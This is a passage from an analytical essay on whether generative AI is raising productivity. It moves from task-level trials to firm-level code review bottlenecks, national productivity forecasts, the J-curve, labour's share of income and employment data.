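| Coding at three large firms | Normal work | −21% |
| Customer support with suggested replies | Normal work | −13% |
| Taobao customer service with an agent, all chats | Normal work | −3% |
| Open-source coding, early 2025 | Developers, before the coin flip | +19% |
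| Open-source coding, late 2025, returning developers | Developers, before the coin flip | −18% |
| Open-source coding, late 2025, new recruits | Developers, before the coin flip | −4% |

Time savings are mostly larger in studies where researchers set the tasks. The people and tools also differ between studies, so the choice of task can't explain the whole gap. But applying the 40% saving from the writing trial to an entire office job probably overstates the benefit. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which uses survey answers about 156 work activities, the average saving was only 1.9%, and even the largest savings were about 12%.

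Faster work can also be worse work, or create work for someone else. In the case study of coding agents, 55% of the respondents who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. A trial that times only the person who made the material would not count those hours. AI can also affect what people learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers, in which those who used AI during a learning task scored 17% lower on a later test taken without AI and saved no significant time. The German apprentices, however, understood their tasks no worse after using AI, at least when Brosch and colleagues tested them immediately afterwards.

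Studies can also understate the current speedup because they tested older models. The Taobao trial appeared in May 2026 but tested an agent from August 2024, and the METR study that found a slowdown used tools from early 2025. By May 2026, METR reported that coding agents could complete some software projects that would take a person days or weeks. Estimates for newer agents are larger, though they rest on more assumptions. For example, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation starts from an eightfold increase in the code they merged per day and assumes that each line is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

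### Why large gains on tasks fit both outcomes

We should expect large time savings on some tasks whether AI settles as a tool or transforms work, because even a tool has to save time on something to be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of trials finding substantial savings on some office tasks is 0.95 if AI stays a tool and 0.99 if it transforms work. A reader who starts at even odds and sees such savings should raise the probability of transformation only from 50% to 51%. Consistent failure to find savings would be more informative, because it would favour "tool" by five to one (0.05 / 0.01). METR's first experiment pointed in that direction for expert programmers using early-2025 tools, but its result can't be extended to today's agents.

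Employers can respond to the same productivity gain in different ways. If AI helps 100 support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour, their company can resolve the same number of issues with 87 workers, or keep all 100 and resolve 15% more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or the total demand for workers. They note that firms might hire more novices because AI makes them more productive, or develop AI that replaces them.

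The share of a job that AI speeds up matters as much as the size of the speedup. In the Taobao trial, the agent was much faster on the chats it could resolve alone, but only about one chat in seventeen was eligible for it. If agents could now handle most of Taobao's chats, the case for transformation would be much stronger, even if they took as long per chat as the agent in the trial did.

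## Checking whether faster tasks raise a firm's output

A firm's product usually passes through many tasks and several people before it reaches a customer, so speeding up one task may do little to raise the firm's output, as happened with Taobao's agent. A bottleneck task is one that limits total output however fast the other tasks become.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a software team spends 30% of its time writing code and 70% on everything else, such as working out what customers want, checking each other's code and testing. AI then makes the team 30% more productive at coding. If a finished feature used to take one unit of time, it now takes 0.70 for the other work and 0.30 / 1.30 ≈ 0.23 for the code:

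output = 1 / (0.70 + 0.30 / 1.30) ≈ 1.07

The team finishes about 7% more features. If coding took no time, the other 70% of the work would still remain, so output would rise by 43% (1 / 0.70 ≈ 1.43), and better coding tools could not raise it further. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The 7% assumes that the team moves the hours it saves into its other work. If the programmers do nothing but program, and the people who check and test are already busy, the extra code waits in a queue and output doesn't rise at all. The sum also assumes that faster coding leaves the other tasks as they were. Suppose checking code takes 10% of the team's time, and code written with AI takes half as long again to check. Then:

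output = 1 / (0.60 + 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.30 / 1.30) ≈ 1.02

Most of the gain has been lost, but the limit on the team's output rises steeply as AI takes over more of the work. If AI did half of the work instantly, output could double, and if it did 90%, output could rise tenfold.

### What happened when software firms adopted agents

Two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton (2026), ran the most detailed test of this arithmetic in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks what engineering teams do. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records cover each stage of a piece of software, from the first lines of code to the finished feature, and include when each firm adopted AI.

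Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI at different times. In a made-up example, one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. If the first firm's output grows by 8% over the summer and the second's by 5%, they would attribute the three-point difference to the agents. This works only if the two firms would have grown at the same rate without AI. Chen and Stratton think that is plausible, because legal and security checks on new software take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. A firm that adopts agents as part of a wider reorganization would still distort the comparison.

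The researchers estimated the effects of agents and assistants separately. Assistants are the earlier tools that suggest code as a person works. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a pull request is a larger batch of changes that a developer submits for approval. To measure finished output, the researchers counted the work items and whole projects that firms marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work.

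| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
| Finished output | No clear change | No clear change; a rise above 12% ruled out |

Firms might have started putting more work into each Jira item, which would hide a real gain. Chen and Stratton checked for this by training a model to predict how long each item would take an engineer, and found no sign that items had grown.

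The 7% in the simple sum is below the 12% ceiling, so the output figures alone don't prove that AI slowed any other task. The amount of code is more informative. The sum assumes that the team writes only the code it can finish, so code also rises by 7%, but the real firms wrote 30% more. Some of that code must have been waiting, thrown away or rewritten, or else the same features contained more code than before.

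A version of the paper dated 14 November raised the estimates. It uses data up to August 2026 from 655 firms, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, an essay by a software engineer (Woodruff, 2026). In this version, agents raised lines of code by 44% and resolved Jira items by 13.7%, an effect Chen and Stratton call borderline, so the August ceiling of 12% is out of date. If 13.7% is right, a little under a third of the gain in code reached finished output (13.7 / 44 ≈ 0.31), a share economists call the pass-through. Better agents or the extra months firms had to adapt could explain the higher estimates, but the two versions also cover different sets of firms, so they don't establish a trend.

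Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment in the August version. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, counted from LinkedIn profiles, and a fall of more than 13.8% in its engineers, counted from activity on Jellyfish. The limit on total staff is tight, but it covers many people who don't work with code. If, hypothetically, engineers were a fifth of the staff, losing 13.8% of them would cut total staff by only 2.8%, which is within the 2.9% limit. So the estimates rule out large cuts in total staff, but not the loss of about one engineer in seven.

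### How code review became the constraint

Before a developer's new code goes into a product, another developer normally reads it and either approves it or sends it back. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In the November figures Woodruff reports, the time from submission to approval rose by 56%. Code waited 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review took 59% longer.

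Agents add to reviewers' load by producing more code and drafts that need more repair. Firms responded by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 23% and labour spent on review rose by 43%. Hiring more reviewers is slow because they need to know the product. In 83% of reviews, the reviewer was already familiar with that part of the code. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

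Some of the delay may be deliberate caution. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly across the firms, which suggests reviewers were catching the extra mistakes.

Other organisations have handled the same increase in code by reading it less closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that ordered its developers to double their output. Ten months later, each developer had about 1.5 times as many pull requests merged, after adjusting for the calendar month. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many, and people increasingly approved code without comment while automated tools took over much of the checking. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. That is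 encouraging, although some faults take a long time to surface.

AI agents may not be the cause when reviewers become less strict. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers on 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened on projects without agents. These results fit poorly with Chen and Stratton's. Jellyfish's customers pay for software to monitor their engineering, so they are probably stricter than most companies, and review may hold back their output more. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

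### From code to software that people use

Data from individual programmers show a similar loss between stages. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

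| Stage | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Lines of code rose seventeenfold, while releases rose only 30%. Developers chose when to adopt the AI tools, perhaps often at the start of a busy period, so the early rows may overstate the tools' effect. The matching and placebo tests with non-AI tools reduce that worry.

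Demirer, Musolff and Yang summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. A value of zero means that the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. With equal weights on the two inputs (my numbers would differ with other weights, but the pattern would not), the standard formula is:

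output = (0.5 × AI's contribution⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If human effort stays the same, doubling AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and making AI's contribution unlimited raises output by only 26%.

Even a release is of little value if nobody uses it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

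### What executives see in revenue and profit

Few industries record their work as closely as software does, so researchers studying the rest of the economy mostly survey managers. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 US financial executives near the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). AI adoption was widespread, but firms planned to spend little on it. The median firm with at least 500 workers expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median smaller firm $12,500. In both groups that came to only a few hundred dollars per employee, and more than half of the money went to subscriptions, services and training.

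The typical firm therefore bought little new equipment, unlike firms in earlier waves of computing. This makes AI cheap to try and easy to cancel. It also means nearly all the reported productivity gain is in total factor productivity, as when the same bakers and ovens produce more bread. But Baslandze and colleagues measure that gain in revenue, so it can also include higher profit margins, which are not extra output.

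Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways. They used executives' estimates of how AI had changed revenue and headcount to calculate that AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025. They also asked executives to judge output per worker directly, and the executives put the gain at roughly 2%. The researchers think the second figure may be higher because revenue lags behind real improvements or doesn't reflect better quality. Executives may also overrate AI, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

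Both figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Executives chose from ranges, and the researchers counted "1 to 5%" as 3%. If executives at one firm in five chose that range for revenue and the rest reported no change, the average would be 0.6%, whether the true gain at the firms in that range was 1% or 5%.

The gains were associated mainly with better products and with reaching or serving customers more effectively, and much less with cutting labour costs. That helps explain how revenue per worker could rise without many job losses. But a firm that wins customers with AI may be taking them from a competitor, so the country may gain less than these firms do.

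Fewer firms see an effect on profit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, which the consultancy McKinsey published in August 2026, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and the share had stopped growing. That figure counts a company that gained a tenth of a percent the same as one that doubled its profit. But productivity can also rise without raising profit. If every accounting firm does an audit in half the time, competition may push down the price of audits until clients get the whole benefit and the firms' profits return to their earlier level.

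Company accounts are consistent with the surveys. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports data from the investment firm Apollo showing that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at firms in the S&P 500 share index, excluding the seven biggest technology companies. A gain of 0.6% would be hard to see in such figures, because prices, demand and wages move them by more than that every year. But the flat figures make it unlikely that AI has already raised productivity by 10% or 20% at most large companies.

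### Firms where the gains get through

Faster work raises a firm's output most directly when the task is nearly the whole product. A customer support department's main product is resolved issues, so when Brynjolfsson and colleagues found 15% more resolved issues per hour, most of that gain was already a gain in the department's output. Faster programming raises output less directly, because a programmer's commit is much further from anything a customer pays for.

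McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to study industrial AI in US manufacturing over a longer period, using data for 2017 and 2021. After adopting it, firms at first became less productive and less profitable and held more half-finished goods in stock. They gained only later, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. The early losses fell mainly on older businesses, which had more existing practices to change. These firms also shed workers despite their early losses. The data predate ChatGPT, and industrial AI is built into production lines, so generative AI may follow a quicker or shallower curve. The findings are still a reason not to judge a technology by its first year in a firm.

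### Why gains can stay small until AI can take neighbouring steps

The bottleneck sum treats each task separately. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work in which the order of tasks matters. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI only drafts the report, the data scientist has to check the draft. If AI fetches the data, analyses them and drafts the report in one go, the data scientist still checks only the report. The longer chain saves more work for the same amount of checking, but it is more likely to go wrong somewhere.

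In an invented example, three consecutive steps take a person 30 minutes each. Instructing AI and checking its result takes 25 minutes, however many steps it does, and if anything is wrong the person has to start again. If AI gets each step right 80% of the time, using it for one step takes 25 / 0.8 ≈ 31 minutes on average, slightly longer than by hand. Using it for all three takes 25 / 0.8³ ≈ 49 minutes on average, compared with 90 by hand.

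| AI's success rate on each step | Quickest arrangement | Person's time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | All three steps by hand | 90 minutes |
| 60% | All three steps by hand | 90 minutes |
| 70% | AI does all three, one check | 73 minutes |
| 80% | AI does all three, one check | 49 minutes |
| 90% | AI does all three, one check | 34 minutes |

Improving AI from 50% to 60% saves nothing. Somewhere between 60% and 70%, the job changes from doing the work to checking it, and every improvement after that adds to the savings. A study that tested AI on one step at a time would have found it useless even at 80%.

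Demirer and colleagues assume that in the short run, firms keep their existing jobs and use AI within them. Over a longer period, firms can also redesign those jobs. A firm that once passed work between several specialists might have AI do most of the steps and employ one person, possibly with less training, to supervise. This saves the time spent handing work over, and it can abruptly change pay and the demand for skills.

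The model also helps explain why a job's exposure to AI is a poor guide to how much AI is used in it. A teacher preparing a lecture does the research, slides and examples one after another, so they can be handed to AI together. In tutoring, the same activities are mixed with constant questions between tutor and student. So two jobs can have equal shares of exposed work but very different scope for automation.

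Demirer and colleagues tested the idea of chains by combining lists of tasks in each occupation with data on how people use Claude. The steps people gave to AI tended to be consecutive. People in occupations whose exposed steps were scattered used AI for fewer of them. People were also more likely to use AI for a given step in occupations where they used it for the neighbouring steps. The order of the steps came from a language model, so errors in it could affect all three results. The tests support the idea, but they compare occupations and don't follow firms over time, so the sudden reorganisation remains a prediction.

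### How to read a small effect today

If AI settles as a tool, we should expect firms to see small gains, because people keep doing the tasks that limit output. The chain model also predicts small gains shortly before a reorganisation. A 44% rise in code and a 14% rise in finished work therefore justify neither extending the 14% in a straight line nor assuming that a jump is coming. People can excuse any disappointing result by saying that a firm hasn't yet reached a threshold for larger gains, unless they say in advance what crossing it would look like.

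In software, the main bottleneck to watch is code review. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. Chen and Stratton's November version simulates how much difference this would make. If review keeps improving only at its present pace, software output in their model rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341%. One way to test which is happening is to measure whether the time needed to approve a change starts to fall. Woodruff points out that it would also fall if firms stopped reading the code. Faster approval would be evidence that the bottleneck was easing only if bugs and outages did not rise in the following months.

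## Checking whether national productivity has changed

AI can raise output at some firms without visibly changing national productivity, because those firms and the tasks AI speeds up in them are only part of the economy. Economists have a rule for how much a saving in one part of the economy should raise national productivity, and most cautious forecasts about AI use it.

### How savings on tasks add up

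The rule is Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy affected × cost saving there

If trucking makes up 3% of the economy and better route planning cuts its costs by 10%, the country can produce the same goods with about 0.3% less labour and capital. The rule works best for small changes. If AI made a task almost free, the gain might be larger than the rule predicts because people would buy much more of it, or smaller because other tasks would limit output.

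Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the rule to the next ten years. He multiplies four numbers, which Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out one by one. He starts from an estimate that 19.9% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their share of GDP, are exposed to AI. He then assumes that using AI will be profitable for 23% of those:

0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046

AI therefore affects 4.6% of the economy, which is the "about 5% of tasks" in his forecast. He expects it to save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks. Labour makes up 57% of their total cost, so the total falls by about 15%:

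0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.154

The national gain is the product of the two results:

0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.007

The forecast puts total factor productivity 0.7% higher after ten years than it would be without AI, which adds 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. The forecast gain in GDP is slightly larger, at around 1%, because it includes the extra equipment that firms would buy.

### Which assumption drives the disagreement

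Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula but change three of the inputs, and their result is almost ten times as large as his. The last column shows what Acemoglu's result would be if he changed only that row's input.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Added growth per year if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 0.21 points |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 0.15 points |
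| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 0.10 points |
| Labour's share of their cost | 57% | 57% | 0.07 points |
| **Added growth per year** | **0.07 points** | **0.68 points** | |

Exposure matters most, and the evidence for the higher figure, 60%, is weak. That figure comes from a study that rated work by the abilities it requires. A nurse needs to read and reason all day, but AI can't bathe a patient, so this method can count a lot of work that AI can't do. But the 19.9% figure is probably too low by now, because it comes from ratings made in 2023, before agents were in wide use.

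The change to profitability has better support. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, based on costs at the time. Using it for a decade assumes that AI costs won't fall in that time. If they fall by 22% a year, the rate at which computing had been getting cheaper, the same study implies that AI would be profitable for about half of exposed tasks within ten years. At 50% a year, the share would be about 80%.

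Acemoglu estimates the cost saving by averaging the 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing trial with an early result of 14% from the customer support study. He left out the Copilot trial because its task, building a toy web server, was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel include that trial and use a later, higher figure for customer support. Acemoglu's lower estimate looks safer, since so little of the extra code at software firms became finished work.

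Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2% (0.046 × 0.27) of the country's labour costs by the end of the decade he covers, but in August 2026 US workers told Bick and colleagues that AI was already saving them 2.1% of all work hours. Either his forecast is too low, or workers overestimate the saving, or they don't turn the saved time into output. Executives told Baslandze and colleagues of a 0.6% gain in revenue per employee for 2025 alone, which also makes the forecast look low. Both survey figures depend on people's own estimates, so they are not enough to refute his forecast.

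Other forecasts are mostly higher than Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD start from his method and get 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to their abstract as quoted in himaginary's Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). *AI Economics* (2026) contrasts his result with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which is based on how people use Claude. Haskel and Corrado cite forecasts for labour productivity that range from 0.12 points (Acemoglu's) to 3.5.

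Most of these forecasts are closer to "tool" than to "transformation". Adding 0.68 points to the 2.0% growth that Korinek and colleagues assume for 2030 without AI gives about 2.7%, which is much closer to their modest scenario (2.4%) than to their substantial one (5.4%). Acemoglu therefore disagrees with Aghion and Bunel mainly about how useful a tool AI will be. Only the highest forecasts, such as 3.5 points, reach the substantial scenario.

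All the calculations with this formula leave out some ways AI could matter more. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards because machines improve faster than people, by at least 5 percentage points a year in their historical data. At that rate, a machine that costs the same as a worker today would cost about 39% less in ten years (1 − 1/1.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.39), and the saving would keep growing, which a forecast with one fixed saving leaves out.

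AI could also speed up research, which would raise productivity even in industries where nobody uses AI. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises Acemoglu for setting this possibility aside in one sentence, and argues that using more computing in research could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their figure of 0.68 points, so they say it may be a lower bound. Federal Reserve staff say AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development, and Carollo and colleagues cite AI's work on proteins and on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. But a proof or a new material still has to become a product before it raises output per hour.

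### What the figures for 2026 show

US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year after that, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). The latest figure is above the post-2007 average and slightly below the earlier one.

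The same release also included a higher figure for the third quarter alone. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives that quarter's growth as an annual rate, which is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Productivity actually rose about 0.9% in the quarter. For growth over the whole year to reach 2.1%, productivity must have grown at an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the previous three quarters. A single quarter's figure is not useful evidence of AI's effect, because quarterly growth varies by more than AI could plausibly explain.

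AI's likely contribution to productivity growth is too small to distinguish from such movements. It depends on how fast the time saved is increasing. In the Bick survey, time saved rose from 1.6% of work hours in late 2024 to 2.1% in August 2026, or about 0.3 points a year. Even if workers put every saved hour into equally productive work, this would add only about 0.3 points to annual growth in output per hour.

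Productivity has risen faster in recent years than just before the pandemic, but Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026 and found that AI had so far had a small effect on national productivity. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

Industry data support the finding of a small effect. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but that AI use explained little of the national pickup since late 2022. The gains were also concentrated. If you add industries together starting with the weakest, their combined contribution doesn't rise above zero until you have included about 64% of the economy. If AI were already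 raising productivity across office work, the gains should have been more widespread.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares productivity growth in sectors highly exposed to AI, such as finance and professional services, with growth in less exposed ones, such as construction and hospitality. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed sectors, but it did so before generative AI too, and the gap has not clearly widened. This comparison is a better test than the national total because a recession or a change in interest rates affects both groups. It can still miss gains that appear in the less exposed sectors, for example when a construction company gets cheaper legal advice from a law firm that uses AI.

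Official statistics can miss other gains. Statisticians often estimate a service's output by dividing its revenue by a price index. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft the same number of contracts and halves its fee. If the price index misses the lower fee, the statistics will count the firm's output as having fallen by half.

### Why building data centres is not evidence of gains from use

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre is never used. Spending on AI therefore shows how much investors expect from it, and evidence of gains from using it has to come from other data.

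Spending on data centres and the computers in them has reached about 2.5% of US GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate what GDP would have been without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment accounted for about 1 point of that. An imported server counts as investment and is then subtracted as an import, so it adds nothing directly to GDP. Furman concludes that the extra spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The effect is about 0.6% if it includes the rise in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more.

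Part of that 0.6% comes from the work of people who would otherwise have been unemployed. Their work raises GDP but not necessarily output per hour. Furman leaves any productivity gain from AI out of the calculation and describes the signs of one as "debatable and not large".

Investors sometimes quote much bigger numbers. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes about 1.3 percentage points of roughly 2% growth over three quarters to AI investment. That figure shows which spending grew. Furman also estimates what would have happened without the boom, when lower interest rates would have allowed more investment in other things, such as housing. Neither number measures how much more people produce with AI.

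The investment is some evidence of what firms expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer these expectations from the spending of the five largest US technology firms, which came to $380 billion in 2025. They calculate that spending on the scale projected through 2027 would make sense if a boom raised productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. The firms may know more than outsiders about what is coming, but they can also be wrong, and Wachter and Wachter note that the firms risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow enough.

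### The productivity J-curve

Many economists explain the weak figures with the productivity J-curve, which McElheran and colleagues observed in factories. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the national version. When firms adopt a major new technology, their employees spend time learning it and redesigning how work gets done. This work is an investment that pays off later, but the statistics include the hours spent on it and mostly leave out what those hours produce.

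In an invented example, a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. For two years, five of them work on reorganisation. Afterwards, all 100 work in production, and the better organisation raises output by 10%.

| Year | Employees reorganising | Output in the statistics | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
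| 3 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Measured productivity first falls by 5%, although nobody has become less productive. It then rises by 16%, from 95 to 110, although the real improvement is 10%. The 16% figure is too high because the statistics count the whole recovery as greater efficiency and omit the earlier work that made it possible.

Computers and electricity are two famous precedents. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle now called the Solow paradox. US productivity growth picked up about nine years later. Electricity took longer. Early electric factories kept the layout of older ones, in which a central engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Once each machine had its own small motor, owners could place machines in the order of the work, which made the assembly line possible. The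 change came only after 1914–17, according to the historian Paul David, whom Rinehart (2026) cites in testimony to a US Senate committee.

The growth rates in the table come from Aghion and Bunel, who leave out 1914–20 because of the First World War and its aftermath.

| Technology | Early milestone | Growth before | Growth during the boom | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, in Europe | Public power stations, 1882 | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–32) | 1.4% (1933–38) |
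| Computers, in the US | Microprocessor, 1971 | 1.4% (1984–95) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–17) |

The delay was more than 30 years for electricity and about 25 for computers. These delays are hard to apply to AI because the result depends on when AI began. Aghion and Bunel count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so a 30-year delay ends about now. If we count from the release of ChatGPT, it ends in the 2050s. The precedents are also a biased sample, because people remember electricity and computers for eventually raising productivity. A technology that never raises productivity has the same disappointing early years.

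Neither boom was as large as the transformation some people expect from AI. Electricity added 1.3 percentage points to annual growth and computers added 0.8, and in both cases growth later fell below its starting rate. An extra 1.3 points would put US growth in 2030 at about 3.3%, still closer to the modest scenario than to the substantial one.

### What would count against the J-curve

According to the J-curve, weak productivity figures today could be followed by strong growth later. Without a deadline, people can use it to explain away any number of disappointing years. But some of its claims can be checked.

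One implication of the J-curve is that firms are now doing a lot of uncounted work. To hide a gain of 1% of GDP, reorganisation would have to take up working time worth 1% of GDP. If labour's share of GDP is 60%, that is about 1.7% of all work hours, or 40 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. This is plausible, since the average worker reports saving slightly more than that, 50 minutes, with AI. A survey could ask how much time people spend learning AI and redesigning their work around it. If the answer were five minutes a week, the J-curve could be hiding only a small gain.

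Early adopters should also recover first. McElheran and colleagues studied factories over four years, long enough to see gains after the initial losses. By about 2028, then, office firms that reorganised around generative AI in 2023 and 2024 should be ahead of similar firms that waited. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap between highly exposed and less exposed sectors. If early adopters' gains are large, that gap should widen at around the same time.

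A national deadline follows from the scenarios. In the substantial one, GDP is 8.3% above its course without AI in 2030 and grows by 5.4% that year, when it would otherwise have grown by 2.0%. So in 2029 it must already be almost 5% above that course:

1.083 × 1.020 / 1.054 ≈ 1.048

If the gain so far is close to zero, that requires about 1.6 points of extra growth a year in 2027, 2028 and 2029. With normal growth of around 2%, output per hour would have to rise by about 3.6% a year. If growth averages less than 2.5% over those three years, the upturn predicted by the J-curve will have been too late or too weak for even the substantial scenario. Supporters could still argue that the delay is longer, as it was for electricity, but they would then be forecasting a transformation well after the early 2030s.

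*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the J-curve's "harvest phase". Growth of 2.1% in the year to the third quarter does not look like a liftoff. One year of ordinary growth can't refute the claim, but two more such years would make it hard to defend.

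### Why workers' share of income is falling

The division of income can change while productivity stays ordinary. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that a different measure of workers' share, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for businesses outside farming, fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, its lowest since 1947.

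Readers can compare how far each measure has fallen, but they can't compare these percentages with the 45% labour share in the extreme scenario, which starts from about 60%. The measures cover different parts of the economy and differ in whether they count the work of self-employed people.

Most of the fall in workers' share of national income happened before generative AI existed. The Bureau's measure was 63.9% in early 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. In a November 2026 speech, Barr of the Federal Reserve dated the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

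Phillips attributes the more recent fall to workers having lost bargaining power since the pandemic, when employers briefly struggled to hire. He also cites JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on companies' capital has been unusually high since the pandemic. Profits have also been rising quickly. They grew 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Crosby.

Replacing people with AI could explain only a small part of the long decline in the labour share. Korinek and colleagues' figures imply that AI was used in about 1.4% of the country's work in mid-2026. If it had replaced people in all of that work, and all their wages had gone to the owners of firms, the labour share would have fallen by roughly 0.014 × 60 ≈ 0.8 points at most. The Bureau's measure fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, and by 11 points since 2000. The estimate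 of AI use is conservative, but doubling it would still leave most of the long decline unexplained.

AI may be lowering labour's share of income in other ways. Companies that sell chips and computing power are making large profits from the investment boom, and those profits reduce labour's share even if no worker loses a task. Phillips notes that some researchers think AI is already holding down pay, perhaps because workers who fear replacement ask for less. In some economic models, AI eventually drives the labour share towards zero, but the current decline can't test those models because it began in 2001. A better sign of displacement would be the labour share falling much faster in industries highly exposed to AI than in the rest of the economy, excluding companies that sell AI and its equipment.

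## Separating AI's effect on employment from other causes

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). If AI had already put large numbers of people out of work, the rate should have risen. The number of jobs on payrolls did fall by 6,000 in November 2026, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. But a fall that small means little on its own, since the Bureau has just cut its figure for September by 57,000.

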